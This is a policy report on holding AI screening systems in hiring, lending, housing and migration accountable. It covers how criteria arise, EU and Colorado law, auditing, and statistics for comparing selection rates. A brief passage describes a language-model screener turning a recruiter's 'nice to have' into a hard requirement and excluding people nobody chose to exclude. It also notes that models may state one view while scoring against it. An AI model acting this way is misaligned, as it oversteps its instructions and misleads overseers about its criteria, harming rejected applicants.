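# Accountability for AI screening in hiring, lending, housing and migration

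## How screening systems decide, and what makes a criterion harmful

A screening system is software that scores, ranks or filters applicants so that only some advance or get what they applied for. Employers use such systems to choose whom to interview, lenders to decide who gets credit, landlords to pick tenants, and immigration authorities to sort visa and asylum claims. The company that builds the system is the vendor, and the organisation that uses it is the deployer. Every system applies screening criteria, which are features of an applicant that raise or lower the chance of passing. People write some criteria by hand, and software learns others from data. Accountability for a screening system means finding out which criteria it applies, whether they do harm, and who has to act if they do.

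The best figures on use are for hiring. Hale (2026), in *Workday accused of AI bias in job screening, faces California lawsuit*, cites a Reuters figure that more than four in five US employers use AI tools to hire or screen. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, put the share that screens or ranks with algorithms above 90%. The figures may differ because the definitions do, since a keyword filter is an algorithm but few people would call it AI.

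Applicants suing the software company Workday for discrimination say, citing a Workday witness, that its recruiting platform took in more than 356 million applications in 2024 and that employers made more than 27 million offers through it. That is about 13 applications for every offer. Both figures appear in BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026), which is based largely on Reuters reporting. It is unclear how many of the applications a model scored, because Workday's customers can switch its AI features on or off.

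### Why institutions adopt these systems, and why critics object

Employers automated screening because they were getting more applications than they could handle. According to *Hidden Workers*, a 2021 report by Harvard Business School and the consultancy Accenture, the average job posting drew almost 120 applicants in the early 2010s. By the end of the decade, a corporate posting drew about 250, of whom the company typically interviewed four to six. Among the largest employers, Google received over 3 million applications in 2024 and McKinsey about 1 million, according to *Help Wanted, Screened by Algorithms* in the University of Miami Law Review.

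The other attraction of software is consistency, because it applies the same rule to every application. In *Recruitment rewired* (2026), the ICO, Britain's data protection regulator, accepts that automated tools help employers handle high volumes quickly and consistently, and members of the public it surveyed agreed that the tools can make choices fairer. Software also doesn't have to be free of bias to improve on human screeners. In Harvard Gazette's *Answer to U.S. labor shortage? 'Hidden' workforce* (2021), Joseph Fuller, who co-wrote *Hidden Workers*, responds to complaints that AI is biased by saying, "Well, so was the old system." Experiments with résumés have repeatedly found discrimination against applicants whose names suggest a particular race.

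Critics reply that a consistent system also applies its mistakes consistently. A recruiter who distrusts career gaps affects only the applications they read, while a filter that penalizes gaps affects every application the company receives. In the survey behind *Hidden Workers*, 88% of the employers who used recruitment software believed it screened out qualified candidates for high-skilled jobs, and 94% believed so for middle-skilled ones. They kept using it, according to Fuller, because companies reward recruiters for filling posts quickly and cheaply, and don't check whether new hires stay or do well.

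### One application, stage by stage

A hypothetical employer receives 10,000 applications for similar jobs, 6,000 from group A and 4,000 from group B. Its screening tool advances 1,000 applicants, 690 from A and 310 from B. Among other things, the tool deducts points for any career gap longer than twelve months. Of the 10,000 applicants, 1,400 have such a gap, and 1,250 of them belong to group B.

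One of them spent fourteen months looking after a sick parent. At intake, software splits her résumé into fields such as job titles, dates and skills. It calculates the gap from the dates, but there may be no field for the reason, if she gave one. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (Zhao and Wei, 2026), a review of recruitment AI, points out that errors at this stage are hard to undo. A scanning error or a rare job title can drop a qualified person from the pool, and even a perfect ranking of the remaining candidates won't bring that person back.

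The tool then scores her application, adding points for skills and experience and subtracting some for the gap. It ranks all 10,000 applicants and sets a cutoff after the top 1,000, and she falls below it.

In practice, a recruiter then looks only at the 1,000 applicants above the cutoff, and the other 9,000 get a rejection email. The recruiter's interviews and the manager's job offers may be careful and fair, but they don't involve applicants below the cutoff.

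Real systems differ in how strictly their cutoffs determine who is rejected. Bommasani and colleagues studied pymetrics, a vendor whose applicants play online games that measure traits such as appetite for risk and processing speed. Each position drew an average of 2,404 applications, too many for anyone to read, so the researchers treat "do not recommend" as a rejection. They note earlier work finding that, where employers have fewer applications, candidates ranked in the bottom half still made the shortlist 18–31% of the time. The ICO heard from more than 30 employers and concluded that many were probably relying on decisions with no meaningful human involvement. Most of those employers had thought their tools only supported a human decision, according to a summary by the law firm DLA Piper (2026).

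### How a criterion gets in

The simplest way for a criterion to enter a screening system is for somebody to type it in. *Hidden Workers* surveyed 2,275 executives in the United States, Britain and Germany in early 2020. Among those whose recruitment software ranked or filtered candidates, 48% used it to filter out middle-skilled applicants with an employment gap of more than six months. Such a rule is easy to find because it is on a settings page, but nobody may have looked at that page for years. For middle-skilled jobs, 72% of employers reused the old posting with slight changes or none, so they add requirements over time and remove few.

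A trained model gets its criteria from examples. For each client, pymetrics trains a model on the gameplay of at least 50 current employees in the role, as examples of people to recommend, and on random profiles from its database, as examples of people not to recommend. The model scores each applicant from 0 to 1 and recommends those above 0.5. The employer influences the model mainly by choosing which employees to include. The model measures how closely applicants resemble current staff, but Bommasani and colleagues did not test whether that resemblance predicts good work.

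The best-known case of this going wrong is a recruiting model that Amazon began building in 2014 and later abandoned. According to ITPro's *Workday hit with claims its AI hiring systems are discriminatory*, the model was trained on a decade of the company's hiring data, which was mostly about men, and learned to favour men and mark down CVs that mentioned all-women colleges. No one had written a rule telling it to do so. Amazon spotted the problem in 2015 and later dropped the project, and the public learned of it from Reuters in October 2018. Amazon has said that its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates, so this is a rare case of insiders catching a harmful criterion before it did much damage.

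With a language model, the criterion can come from the instructions, from sample résumés, or from what the model learned in training. *AutoScreen-FW* (2026) describes a framework that gives the model a small set of résumés to use in assessing new ones. Zhao and Wei give an example in which a recruiter asks for an engineer and mentions that multilingual work would be nice to have, and the system turns that preference into a requirement. The system then excludes people who speak only one language, although nobody chose to exclude them and no settings page records such a choice.

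Asking the model about its criteria helps only a little. *BiasLab* (2026) tested whether ten language models agree that candidates with an employment gap perform as well as others, and all ten leaned towards agreeing. But a model could agree with that statement and still rank people with gaps lower when scoring résumés.

Most large systems mix these methods. An old keyword filter may run first, then a trained ranker, then a language model that writes up the shortlist, so all three kinds of criteria can apply to a single application.

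### Fixed places

The hypothetical employer advances 1,000 people regardless of the pool's quality, so its cutoff is the score of the thousandth-best applicant and changes with the applicant pool. If 500 stronger candidates apply next month, someone who would have passed this month will fail with the same résumé.

Because the number of places is fixed, every wrong pass also displaces someone. With the deduction, 14 of the 1,400 people with long gaps advance. Without it, about 140 would, and the totals would be 620 from group A and 380 from group B. The deduction therefore shifts about 126 passes from people with long gaps to people without them, and a net 70 places from group B to group A. The employer doesn't notice, because it still gets the 1,000 candidates it wanted, most of them presumably decent.

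Some systems instead use a fixed score threshold, as pymetrics does with 0.5. One applicant's pass then doesn't prevent anyone else from passing, and the models recommend an average of 58.2% of applicants per position. Applicants compete for limited places at the next stage, when the employer chooses whom to interview.

### Jobs, loans, homes and visas

The mechanics of screening in hiring also apply in lending, housing and migration. The settings differ in which outcome anyone later observes, who makes the decision, and which law governs it.

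| Setting | Example | Outcome observed later | Who decides | Main law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs | A retailer ranks warehouse applicants by test score | Performance and length of stay of the people hired | The employer, often using a vendor's score | In the US, Title VII of the Civil Rights Act and the statutes on age and disability |
| Loans | A bank scores a request for a car loan | Repayment or default on loans made | The lender | In the US, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and the Fair Credit Reporting Act |
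| Rented homes | A landlord buys a report that turns credit and eviction records into a score | Rent payment by accepted tenants, which the vendor may never learn | The landlord or managing agent | In the US, the Fair Housing Act and the Fair Credit Reporting Act |
| Visas | A consulate sorts visitor applications by estimated risk of overstaying | Departure on time, where exit records exist | A state official | The country's immigration and public law, which may allow distinctions by nationality |

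Lenders have the clearest evidence of outcomes, because they can record whether a borrower missed a payment, whereas "good employee" is often one manager's opinion. Visa applicants are probably in the weakest position, because a country has only one immigration authority, while a person refused by one bank can try another. Visa applicants also usually live outside the country whose courts would hear a complaint.

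### When a criterion is harmful

This report calls a criterion harmful if it shuts people out without predicting what matters, or if it burdens one group when a less burdensome criterion would work as well. This definition is broader than the legal definition of discrimination. A deduction for employment gaps that affected every group equally and predicted nothing would probably break no discrimination law, but it would still deny capable people a chance for no reason.

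The law concentrates on protected groups, which are groups defined by a characteristic such as race, sex, age or disability on which it forbids discrimination. Disparate treatment means treating a person differently because of such a characteristic. The invented employer would clearly be doing this if it took points off for belonging to group B and B were a protected group. Disparate impact occurs when a neutral rule disadvantages a protected group more than others without sufficient justification. European law calls a similar idea indirect discrimination. In the US, an unequal result does not settle a disparate impact claim, even if it fails the four-fifths rule, a rough test for such gaps. The employer can respond that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. The applicant can still win by showing that the employer refused to adopt an alternative that would meet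 its needs with less impact on the group.

Disparate impact usually works through a proxy, a feature that is neutral on its face but correlates with membership of a protected group. A long gap is a strong proxy in the invented pool, where about 31% of group B have one, compared with 2.5% of group A. Real proxies can be much harder to see. The pymetrics games contain no overt demographic information, and the vendor tries to remove bias from every model it produces, yet Bommasani and colleagues found positions where the models recommended Black applicants at markedly lower rates.

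Whether the gap deduction is harmful depends on whether people with long gaps do the job worse, and employers that use it have little evidence either way. *BiasLab* reports finding no published study that settles whether they perform as well once hired. In the *Hidden Workers* survey, about six in ten executives at companies that hired many people from overlooked groups rated them above conventional hires on measures such as productivity and attendance. This is suggestive at best, because these are the opinions of managers who had already chosen to hire such people, and the overlooked groups include veterans and people without degrees as well as people with gaps.

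### Entrenchment

A screening system may keep relying on guesswork for a long time. A criterion is entrenched when it stays in use because the system's own decisions remove the evidence against it, or because many institutions use it.

At the invented employer, only 14 people with long employment gaps get past the screen, and fewer get jobs. Five years later, the company will have almost nobody whose work could show that the deduction was a mistake. Researchers call this problem of missing data selective labels. Worse, if the company trains a new model on its current staff, the model will learn from data in which successful employees rarely have gaps.

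When companies share a screening model, a person it turns down at one company gets the same answer at the next. The vendor pymetrics used 42 of its models at more than one company. Among people who applied to ten positions through pymetrics, 4% were recommended for none of them, more than chance would produce. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) disputes how far sharing limits applicants' chances. If firms share a ranking and each hires the best candidate still available, a person whom the first firm passes over may be at the top of the list for the third. That is right for firms that fill places from a ranked list, but it doesn't help someone whose score falls below a fixed threshold, because the threshold doesn't change when other candidates leave the pool.

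Bommasani and colleagues could rerun the vendor's models and calculate how each applicant would have fared at every position, including those they never applied for. This is one advantage of software over human recruiters, whose past decisions nobody can rerun.

### Four questions of accountability

Accountability comes down to four questions: who must answer, to whom, with what evidence, and with what consequence.

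The invented employer may blame the vendor's model, and the vendor may say that the employer chose the settings. In *Trust by Design* (2026), Workday maintains that its AI makes no hiring decisions and that customers keep full control. According to Strydom's *The Workday Rulings So Far Point at the Employer’s Own Settings* (2026), the US court hearing the case against Workday has so far treated criteria that an employer chose itself as the employer's own act.

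The employer might have to answer to a rejected applicant, a regulator, a judge or its own board, and each can demand different things. The applicant sees only one refusal, while a regulator may be able to ask for the totals and learn that 310 of the 1,000 came from group B. The deduction can't be seen in those totals. To find it, someone needs the tool's settings or a test that changes only the gap in an application.

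The consequence might be a corrected setting, a fine, damages, or nothing. An employer that publishes its totals has provided evidence, but if no one has the power to make it explain them, it can keep the deduction.

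## What must be written down before the system is used

Before anyone can demand a tool's settings, they have to know that the tool exists. Even the organisation using it may not have a full list of its tools. In 2023 New York's state comptroller, Tom DiNapoli, criticised New York City's agencies for patchy oversight of AI. Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC's AI governance* (2026) describes his follow-up, which found that the city still had no complete inventory of its AI tools in April 2026. Agencies report their own tools, and some risk assessments are voluntary. The city's annual report in March listed a record number of algorithmic tools, but it's hard to say how many are missing. A new Office of Algorithmic Accountability was due by June, and by late summer the city had budgeted six posts for it and announced little else.

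Private employers can also lose track of which AI tools they use, since a recruiter may switch on an AI feature in software the company bought years ago for something else.

A basic inventory entry gives the system's name, what it selects for, and who answers for it. Describing what a system selects for is harder than it looks. The pymetrics models, for example, select for resemblance to current staff, so an employer that writes "finds the best candidates" on the form has only recorded what it hopes they do. On who answers for the system, IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* warns that companies point to an organisational chart when they need a named reviewer with authority to decide and a rule for when to step in.

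### What a usable record holds

For the invented employer, a record good enough for later checks would look something like this.

| Item | The invented employer's entry | What it makes possible later |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Pick 1,000 of 10,000 applicants for recruiters to read | Asking whether a criterion has anything to do with the job |
| Inputs | Job titles, skills, dates, and the career gap calculated from the dates | Knowing which feature to vary in a test |
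| Target outcome | Whatever the score should predict, such as managers' ratings | Checking whether it does predict it |
| Cutoff | The score of the thousandth-best applicant | Working out who would pass under a different rule |
| Test results by group | Share of past applicants from A and from B who would pass | Spotting a disparity before launch |
| Version history | The date on which someone added the gap deduction | Matching a refusal to the rules in force that day |
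| Logs | Each applicant's data, score and result | Finding the 1,386 people with long gaps who did not advance |
| Named owner | The person who can remove the deduction | Getting a complaint to someone with power to act |

The logs are probably the most valuable item, because nobody can reconstruct them afterwards. If the employer deletes them, it can still remove the deduction for future applicants, but it can't identify the people the deduction shut out.

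To report test results by group, the tester has to know who belongs to which group, but European data protection law restricts the use of sensitive data such as ethnicity. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) now lets deployers as well as vendors process such data to detect and correct bias, if no other data will do and they follow strict safeguards. It explicitly creates no obligation for deployers to look for bias.

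### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, places its heaviest duties on uses it classes as high-risk. The list in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex III* includes tools that filter job applications or evaluate candidates, tools that score people's creditworthiness, and migration tools that assess the risk a traveller poses or help officials examine visa, asylum and residence applications. The list doesn't name housing. A tenant score that amounts to a credit score might be covered as one, but a landlord could dispute that.

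The European Commission has published examples of which hiring tools count as high-risk. One is a background-check tool that raises alerts for things like "unexplained employment gaps" and sorts applicants by risk. It counts as high-risk even though a person formally reviews the file, because its output heavily influences who advances. The hypothetical employer's tool would almost certainly count too if it is an AI system, but a plain rule that somebody typed into a settings page may fall outside the Act.

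The Commission treats interview schedulers and licence checks as exempt, which seems right. It also exempts software that extracts information from CVs into a database for recruiters to search. This is more doubtful, because intake errors are hard to undo. A misread date can create a false fourteen-month gap in a candidate's work history. A vendor that relies on an exemption must at least write down its reasoning before it sells the product, and authorities can ask to see that reasoning.

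For high-risk systems, the vendor (the Act says "provider") must prepare technical documentation, meet quality standards for its training and test data, run a quality-management system and assess whether the product conforms to the Act. Vendors of hiring and credit tools do this assessment themselves. Among the systems listed in Annex III, outside assessors currently have a role only for biometric ones.

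Deployers have fewer duties. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* summary, they must follow the vendor's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, and monitor it. They must also tell people when the system helps make decisions about them, and public authorities must register their use in an EU database. Deployers must keep the system's logs for at least six months, but an applicant who starts to suspect a pattern after a year of rejections may find that the early logs are gone.

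Some deployers must also assess how the system could affect fundamental rights before they first use it. The European Commission's *Article 27* text puts this duty on public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. The assessment must describe how and how often the deployer will use the system, which groups it may affect, what specific risks they face, how humans will oversee the system, and what happens if harm occurs, including how people can complain. The deployer then sends the results to the national authority that supervises the market.

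The AI Act requires immigration authorities and banks to do this assessment, but not ordinary private employers. An employer may still have to do a data protection impact assessment under the GDPR, the EU's general privacy law. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) describes that as an account of the data processing, its purposes, the risks to people's rights and the measures against them. The two assessments overlap enough that the 2026 regulation lets deployers reuse parts of one in the other.

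The high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. The European Union regulation adopted in July 2026 moved the date for everything listed in Annex III to 2 December 2027. The stated reasons were that technical standards and national authorities weren't ready, and that starting anyway would have raised costs too much.

The treatment of older systems may matter more than the delay. If a vendor puts a hiring tool on the market before 2 December 2027, the high-risk duties don't apply to it until its design changes significantly, and the vendor can keep selling new copies of the same model. Systems intended for public authorities, such as a visa-sorting tool, must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design doesn't change, but a private employer's tool has no such deadline. This gives vendors a reason to launch early and then leave the design alone, even if it contains a harmful criterion.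 The strength of that incentive will depend largely on whether retraining a model counts as a significant change.

### Colorado's two laws

Colorado passed the first broad US state law on AI in important decisions, then replaced it before it took effect. The 2024 Act would have required vendors and deployers to take reasonable care to avoid algorithmic discrimination. Deployers would also have had to run a risk-management programme and carry out annual impact assessments.

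Colorado had already delayed the start of its AI Act from February to 30 June 2026 when Elon Musk's company xAI sued in April to block the law. The federal government moved to join the case. *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Its AI Act* (Levi and Ghaemmaghami, 2026) describes this as the federal government's first intervention against a state AI law. Colorado's attorney general agreed to hold off on enforcing the act, and on 27 April a federal court barred enforcement, according to *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (Scace, 2026). Governor Jared Polis signed the replacement law on 14 May.

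The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027, including decisions about jobs, loans and home leases. The duty of care, the risk-management programme and the impact assessments are gone. These duties remain:

- Deployers must give notice that they use the technology, though a prominent public posting is enough.
- Within 30 days of a refusal, they must describe the decision and the tool's part in it in plain language, and explain how to get details such as the tool's name, its vendor and the kinds of personal data it used.
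- On request, they must let the person correct wrong data, and offer human review "to the extent commercially reasonable".
- Vendors and deployers must keep compliance records for at least three years.

The definition of the technology doesn't mention AI, so it can cover an old keyword filter as well as a trained model. In this respect it is broader than the European law.

These rights would help the woman with the fourteen-month gap less than they appear to. She can't use the right of correction, because her dates are accurate and the right doesn't cover scores. The notice might tell her that the tool used her employment history without mentioning the deduction. She could ask for human review, but an employer with 9,000 rejected applicants may well argue that reviewing them all is not commercially reasonable.

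The attorney general's rules could narrow that gap. The draft, published on 11 August 2026, goes well beyond the statute, according to Fisher Phillips' *Colorado Releases Proposed Rulebook for AI-Assisted Hiring and Employment Decisions* (2026). It specifies what a rejected applicant must be told, who is qualified to do the review, and which records prove that the review happened. The Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) set a public hearing for 26 October, and the statute requires final rules by 1 January.

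Only the attorney general can enforce the new duties. Penalties can reach $20,000 per violation, but until 2030 a company generally gets 60 days to fix a fixable problem first, unless it broke the law knowingly or repeatedly. For the 2026–27 fiscal year, the legislature gave the attorney general's department $46,190 for the work, assuming it needs 0.4 of an extra employee. Applicants can't sue under the Act, but they can still sue under the state's discrimination law, where the court divides fault between vendor and deployer.

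The xAI case could still limit enforcement of Colorado's new law. The court's order, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026), also covers any replacement law passed in the same session. The order bars action over violations that occur up to 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request for a preliminary injunction. The privacy group EPIC, in *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026), thought the new law might make some or all of xAI's claims moot because it removes many of the provisions xAI challenged.

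California regulates these systems partly through privacy law. The California Consumer Privacy Act requires businesses whose data processing poses a significant risk to consumers to regularly submit assessments that weigh the benefits against the risks, but doesn't require them to reveal trade secrets, according to Cen and Alur. Colorado's law covers some data that California's privacy rules on automated decisions exempt, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Colorado Publishes Draft ADMT Regulations* (2026).

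### When the vendor won't explain

Suppose the invented employer notices how few people from group B advance, and asks its vendor why. The vendor answers that its scoring method is a trade secret. The employer is still responsible for its decisions, but it can't explain them to an applicant, a regulator or its own board.

Colorado's law only partly fixes this. Vendors must tell deployers about intended uses, known limitations, categories of training data and material updates, and must give instructions for monitoring and human review. They may withhold trade secrets if they say they are withholding something. The deployer owes the applicant details about the tool only if the vendor supplied them, so the applicant's notice can lack information missing from the vendor's documentation without either the vendor or the deployer breaking the law.

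A deployer has the most leverage before it signs the contract, so that is when it should ask for a full list of inputs and settings, advance notice of each update, logs that it can export, and the right to run test applications through the system and let an outside auditor do the same. Colorado's new law generally voids any clause that makes one party cover liability for the other's part in unlawful discrimination, so a deployer there usually can't use the contract to shift its own liability to the vendor.

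Sometimes the vendor doesn't know the answer either, because its product runs on another company's language model. The AI Act will require a written agreement between the two that sets out the information and technical access the vendor needs. A separate rule applies when a company turns a general-purpose system into a hiring tool. The original developer must then give that company documentation, details of known failure modes and access for testing, unless the developer has clearly ruled out high-risk uses. A sentence in the terms of service might be enough to rule them out.

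The computer scientists Cen and Alur argue that an auditor needs at least black-box access, meaning the ability to submit any input and see the output without seeing how the system works inside. This protects the vendor's code, works on any type of model, and allows tests on made-up cases before launch. An auditor could submit the same résumé twice to the invented employer's tool, once with a fourteen-month gap and once without, and see the score drop. But the auditor has to think of varying the gap, so a list of inputs is useful even when the code stays secret.

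Black-box tests can't show what the developers intended or whether they followed good practice, and they may not produce the evidence that a legal claim needs. Cen and Alur suggest supplementing them with other sources of information or with grey-box access, which exposes some internal values, such as the probabilities behind an output. They think full access, including to the training process, is often unnecessary. That seems right for finding the gap deduction, but to find out who added it and why, an investigator would need the version history and probably some emails.

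### Does the paperwork prevent harm?

Impact assessments are meant to make people more likely to act on a risk by requiring them to describe it before launch. This is plausible, but there is little evidence for it in hiring. Amazon's abandoned recruiting model shows that a company can find a harmful criterion early and drop the project, but no law had required Amazon to write an assessment.

Other evidence suggests that knowing about a problem often isn't enough. Most employers in the *Hidden Workers* survey already believed their software had a problem that an assessment would have identified, and they kept using it. Assessments can also be wrong. Many of the employers the ICO heard from would presumably have described human oversight in an assessment when it barely existed.

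The European assessment doesn't require anyone's approval either. A bank could describe a harmful criterion accurately, send the form to the authority and start using the system the next day. If the criterion broke discrimination law, the form would be evidence against the bank. That gives the bank a reason to fix the criterion, but also to describe it vaguely.

Industry's main objection is cost. Critics of Colorado's 2024 Act called it unworkable and said it would burden small companies most, and Governor Polis complained of a "complex compliance regime" when he signed it. The objection is strongest against assessments that every deployer has to write for itself, because a firm with ten employees can't say much about a model it can't inspect. It is weaker against basic records, because a vendor can write its documentation once for all its customers and software can keep logs automatically.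 The EU has responded by offering small companies simplified documentation and planning a questionnaire template for the rights assessment.

Colorado still requires records but no longer requires assessments, which is defensible on cost. But the required records don't have to include results by group. The hypothetical employer could send every notice and keep every file for three years without ever counting how many people it advances from group B.

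## Comparing selection rates between groups

An employer that knows each applicant's group can count in a few minutes how many people it advances from each. A group's selection rate is the share of its applicants who pass. In the invented example, the employer advances 690 of 6,000 applicants from group A, or 11.5%, and 310 of 4,000 from group B, or 7.75%. Dividing the lower rate by the higher gives an impact ratio of 0.67, so applicants from group B are about two-thirds as likely to pass as those from group A.

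A gap like this could be luck. For a large pool, the usual check is a two-proportion z-test, which divides the gap by the amount it would typically vary if the tool treated both groups alike:

z = (rate A − rate B) / √[p(1 − p)(1/n_A + 1/n_B)]

Here p is the share of all applicants who advance, 10%, and the n's are the sizes of the two groups. The gap is 0.0375 and the denominator is 0.0061, so z is about 6.1. Statisticians conventionally call a result significant when z exceeds 1.96, because chance alone produces a gap that large only 5% of the time. Chance would produce a z of 6.1 about once in a billion tries.

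Suppose a small employer has 60 applicants from group A and 40 from group B, and advances 7 and 3 of them respectively. Its impact ratio is 0.64, slightly worse than the large employer's. The z-test is unreliable with so few people, so an analyst would use Fisher's exact test, which considers every way the ten places could be distributed among the 100 applicants. If the tool ignored group membership, group B would still get three places or fewer about 37% of the time, so this result is no evidence of a real difference.

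| | Large employer | Large employer without the gap deduction | Small employer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants from A and B | 6,000 and 4,000 | 6,000 and 4,000 | 60 and 40 |
| Advanced from A and B | 690 and 310 | 620 and 380 | 7 and 3 |
| Selection rates | 11.5% and 7.75% | 10.3% and 9.5% | 11.7% and 7.5% |
| Impact ratio | 0.67 | 0.92 | 0.64 |
| Significance | z = 6.1 | z = 1.4 | Two-sided exact test, p = 0.74 |

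### What each test misses

Under the four-fifths rule, an impact ratio below 0.80 is a sign of adverse impact, a disparity large enough that the employer should have to justify it. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces US law on job discrimination, and other federal agencies adopted the rule in their 1978 guidelines.

The rule does not account for sample size. If the small employer picked its ten names at random, one group's selection rate would fall below four-fifths of the other's about 74% of the time. *An Analysis of the EEOCC "Four-Fifths" Rule*, written soon after the guidelines came out, found that the rule often flags fair procedures and often clears discriminatory ones.

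The four-fifths rule can also miss a large disparity when most people pass. The EEOC's *Questions & Answers* on the guidelines gives the example of an employer that rejects anyone with an arrest record, which disqualifies 10% of Hispanic applicants and 4% of non-Hispanic white applicants. The pass rates are 90% and 96%, a ratio of 0.94, yet Hispanic applicants are two and a half times as likely to be disqualified. The agencies said they would treat that as adverse impact despite the ratio.

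Significance tests have the opposite weakness, because their results depend heavily on sample size. At the small employer, the exact test would reach the usual 5% level only if group B got no more than one of the ten places. *Testing for adverse impact when sample size is small* (Collins and Morris, 2008) compared several tests and found them of limited value for small samples because they usually miss real differences. *Using Lancaster's Mid-P Correction to the Fisher's Exact Test for Adverse Impact Analyses* (Biddle and Morris, 2011) reviewed an adjustment that tends to detect more of these differences, but it wouldn't change the result for the small employer.

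In very large applicant pools, almost any gap in selection rates is statistically significant. If the invented employer had a million applicants, even an impact ratio of 0.98 would be significant. *Oversampling Higher-Performing Minorities During Machine Learning Model Training Reduces Adverse Impact Slightly* (2023) uses samples of thousands of people and relies on the impact ratio for this reason.

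Many analysts therefore require both a ratio below 0.80 and a significant result. This reduces false alarms, but it misses the arrest-record case and nearly every small employer. A small employer can get a more reliable test by adding up its results over time. Ten rounds like the one above would total 70 of 600 and 30 of 400, with a z of 2.15. The guidelines (EEOC, 2024) let agencies consider evidence from a longer period when the numbers are too small to be reliable.

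Neither test settles whether an employer broke the law, and *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact* (2022) argues against treating the rule as if it did. The EEOC's *Select Issues* (2023), a document on hiring algorithms, called the rule "merely a rule of thumb" and warned that passing it might not be enough to show compliance with the law.

The rule may soon lose its official standing. The Justice Department concluded in a June 2026 opinion that the guidelines' framework conflicts with Title VII, the main US law against job discrimination, according to NT Lakis' *OPM removes Uniform Guidelines references from federal hiring regulations* (2026). The EEOC has sent a proposal to rescind the guidelines to the White House for review, as Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported. It separately planned to rescind the duty to keep selection records by race and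 sex. But National Law Review's *The EEOC’s Regulatory Agenda* (2026) points out that disparate impact is written into Title VII itself, so applicants and state agencies can still bring claims. Employers will therefore probably keep calculating the ratio.

### Which stage, and which applicants

The result depends on which stage the employer measures. Under the federal guidelines, agencies first look at the whole process from application to job offer, called the "bottom line". If that shows no adverse impact, they usually don't examine the individual steps, except for requirements that courts have found unrelated to the job, such as some height minimums.

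Suppose the invented employer's managers hired the same share of applicants from each group. Under this policy the agencies would usually leave the screening tool alone, even though it still rejected group B at a higher rate. The policy only describes how the agencies use their discretion. Someone checking a screening system should also measure the system's own selection rates, since managers who happen to offset its effects this year may not do so next year.

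The employer also has to decide who counts as an applicant. The EEOC counts anyone who has shown interest in the job by whatever route the employer uses, except those who withdraw voluntarily. This leaves out people who never applied because the advert put them off. If the employer in our example announced that people with long career gaps need not apply, and all 1,400 stayed away, its impact ratio would rise from 0.67 to about 0.9 or higher, because the people it shut out would no longer be counted as applicants.

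The guidelines account for this by allowing a smaller gap to count as adverse impact if the employer's actions disproportionately discouraged one group from applying. A larger gap may not count if a special recruiting drive brought in an unusual pool of applicants, which can make a fair procedure look bad. Judging either case requires information about how the employer recruited, which selection rates don't include.

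### Pooling employers and splitting groups

A vendor can pool its results across all its clients or report each job separately. The choice made a large difference for pymetrics, the vendor that has applicants play online games. Across all clients, pymetrics recommended 58.3% of applications from white candidates and 52.5% of those from Black candidates. The ratio of these rates is 0.90, which passes the four-fifths rule. The company's own researchers had also found no cause for concern in the pooled results.

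Bommasani and colleagues then tested each position separately, counting adverse impact only where the ratio was below 0.80 and the result was significant. They found adverse impact against Black applicants in 10.6% of the positions they could test, and about a quarter of all applications from Black candidates went to those positions. If every group had passed at the rate of the most successful group in the affected positions, another 11,513 applications from Black candidates and 29,320 from Asian candidates would have passed. The data begin in December 2018, and these outside researchers published the disparities in 2026.

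Testing hundreds of positions produces some false positives by chance. Before correcting for this, the researchers found adverse impact against Black applicants in 17.6% of positions. They think this figure may matter just as much as the corrected one to a regulator, who is choosing where to investigate rather than reaching a verdict.

Pooling makes more sense when several small employers use the same model in the same way. Each employer may have too few applicants for a separate test, and the guidelines allow evidence from similar use elsewhere. Pooling different models is harder to defend, because a model that favours a group can cancel out one that disfavours it in the combined results.

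Comparing narrower groups of applicants can reveal disparities that do not show up in broad ones. The 1978-era advice was that employers did not need to compare subgroups such as Black women and white men, because a procedure that was fair by race and by sex was unlikely to be unfair to a group defined by both. By 2023 the EEOC was citing Asian women as an example of a group that a tool might harm.

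Each split also leaves fewer people in each comparison and adds another chance of a false alarm. *AgentFairBench* (2026), a test of whether AI agents discriminate, calculated 34 impact ratios from 24 made-up profiles. One ratio fell below 0.80 because a model selected white men's names 50% of the time and Black women's names 65% of the time. The paper treats this as a reason to look closer, not as a finding of adverse impact.

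The guidelines don't require regular calculations for groups below 2% of the workforce or applicant pool. New York City's audit law has a similar exemption, and Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, object that it leaves out groups such as Native Hawaiians altogether. Reporting raw counts for small groups without a ratio seems a reasonable compromise, since several years of counts may be enough to test.

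### When nobody recorded the group

To compare selection rates, an employer must know which group each applicant belongs to. About 60% of the applicants in the pymetrics data had no recorded race. Bommasani and colleagues left those applicants out rather than guess their race. They expect this made them undercount adverse impact, partly because they had to drop every position with fewer than 30 applicants who had stated their race.

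Leaving out people who skip the question is safe only if they resemble those who answered. If the members of group B who skip it mostly have long career gaps, the employer's figures will look better than they should.

The alternative is to infer each person's group from clues such as name and address. Errors in these guesses usually make a disparity look smaller because they mix the two groups. Suppose software assigns the invented employer's applicants to the right group 80% of the time, and its mistakes are unrelated to who passes. It labels 5,600 people as A, of whom about 614 pass, and 4,400 as B, of whom about 386 pass. The measured rates are then 11.0% and 8.8%, which gives an impact ratio of 0.80. The employer narrowly meets the four-fifths rule, although the true ratio is 0.67.

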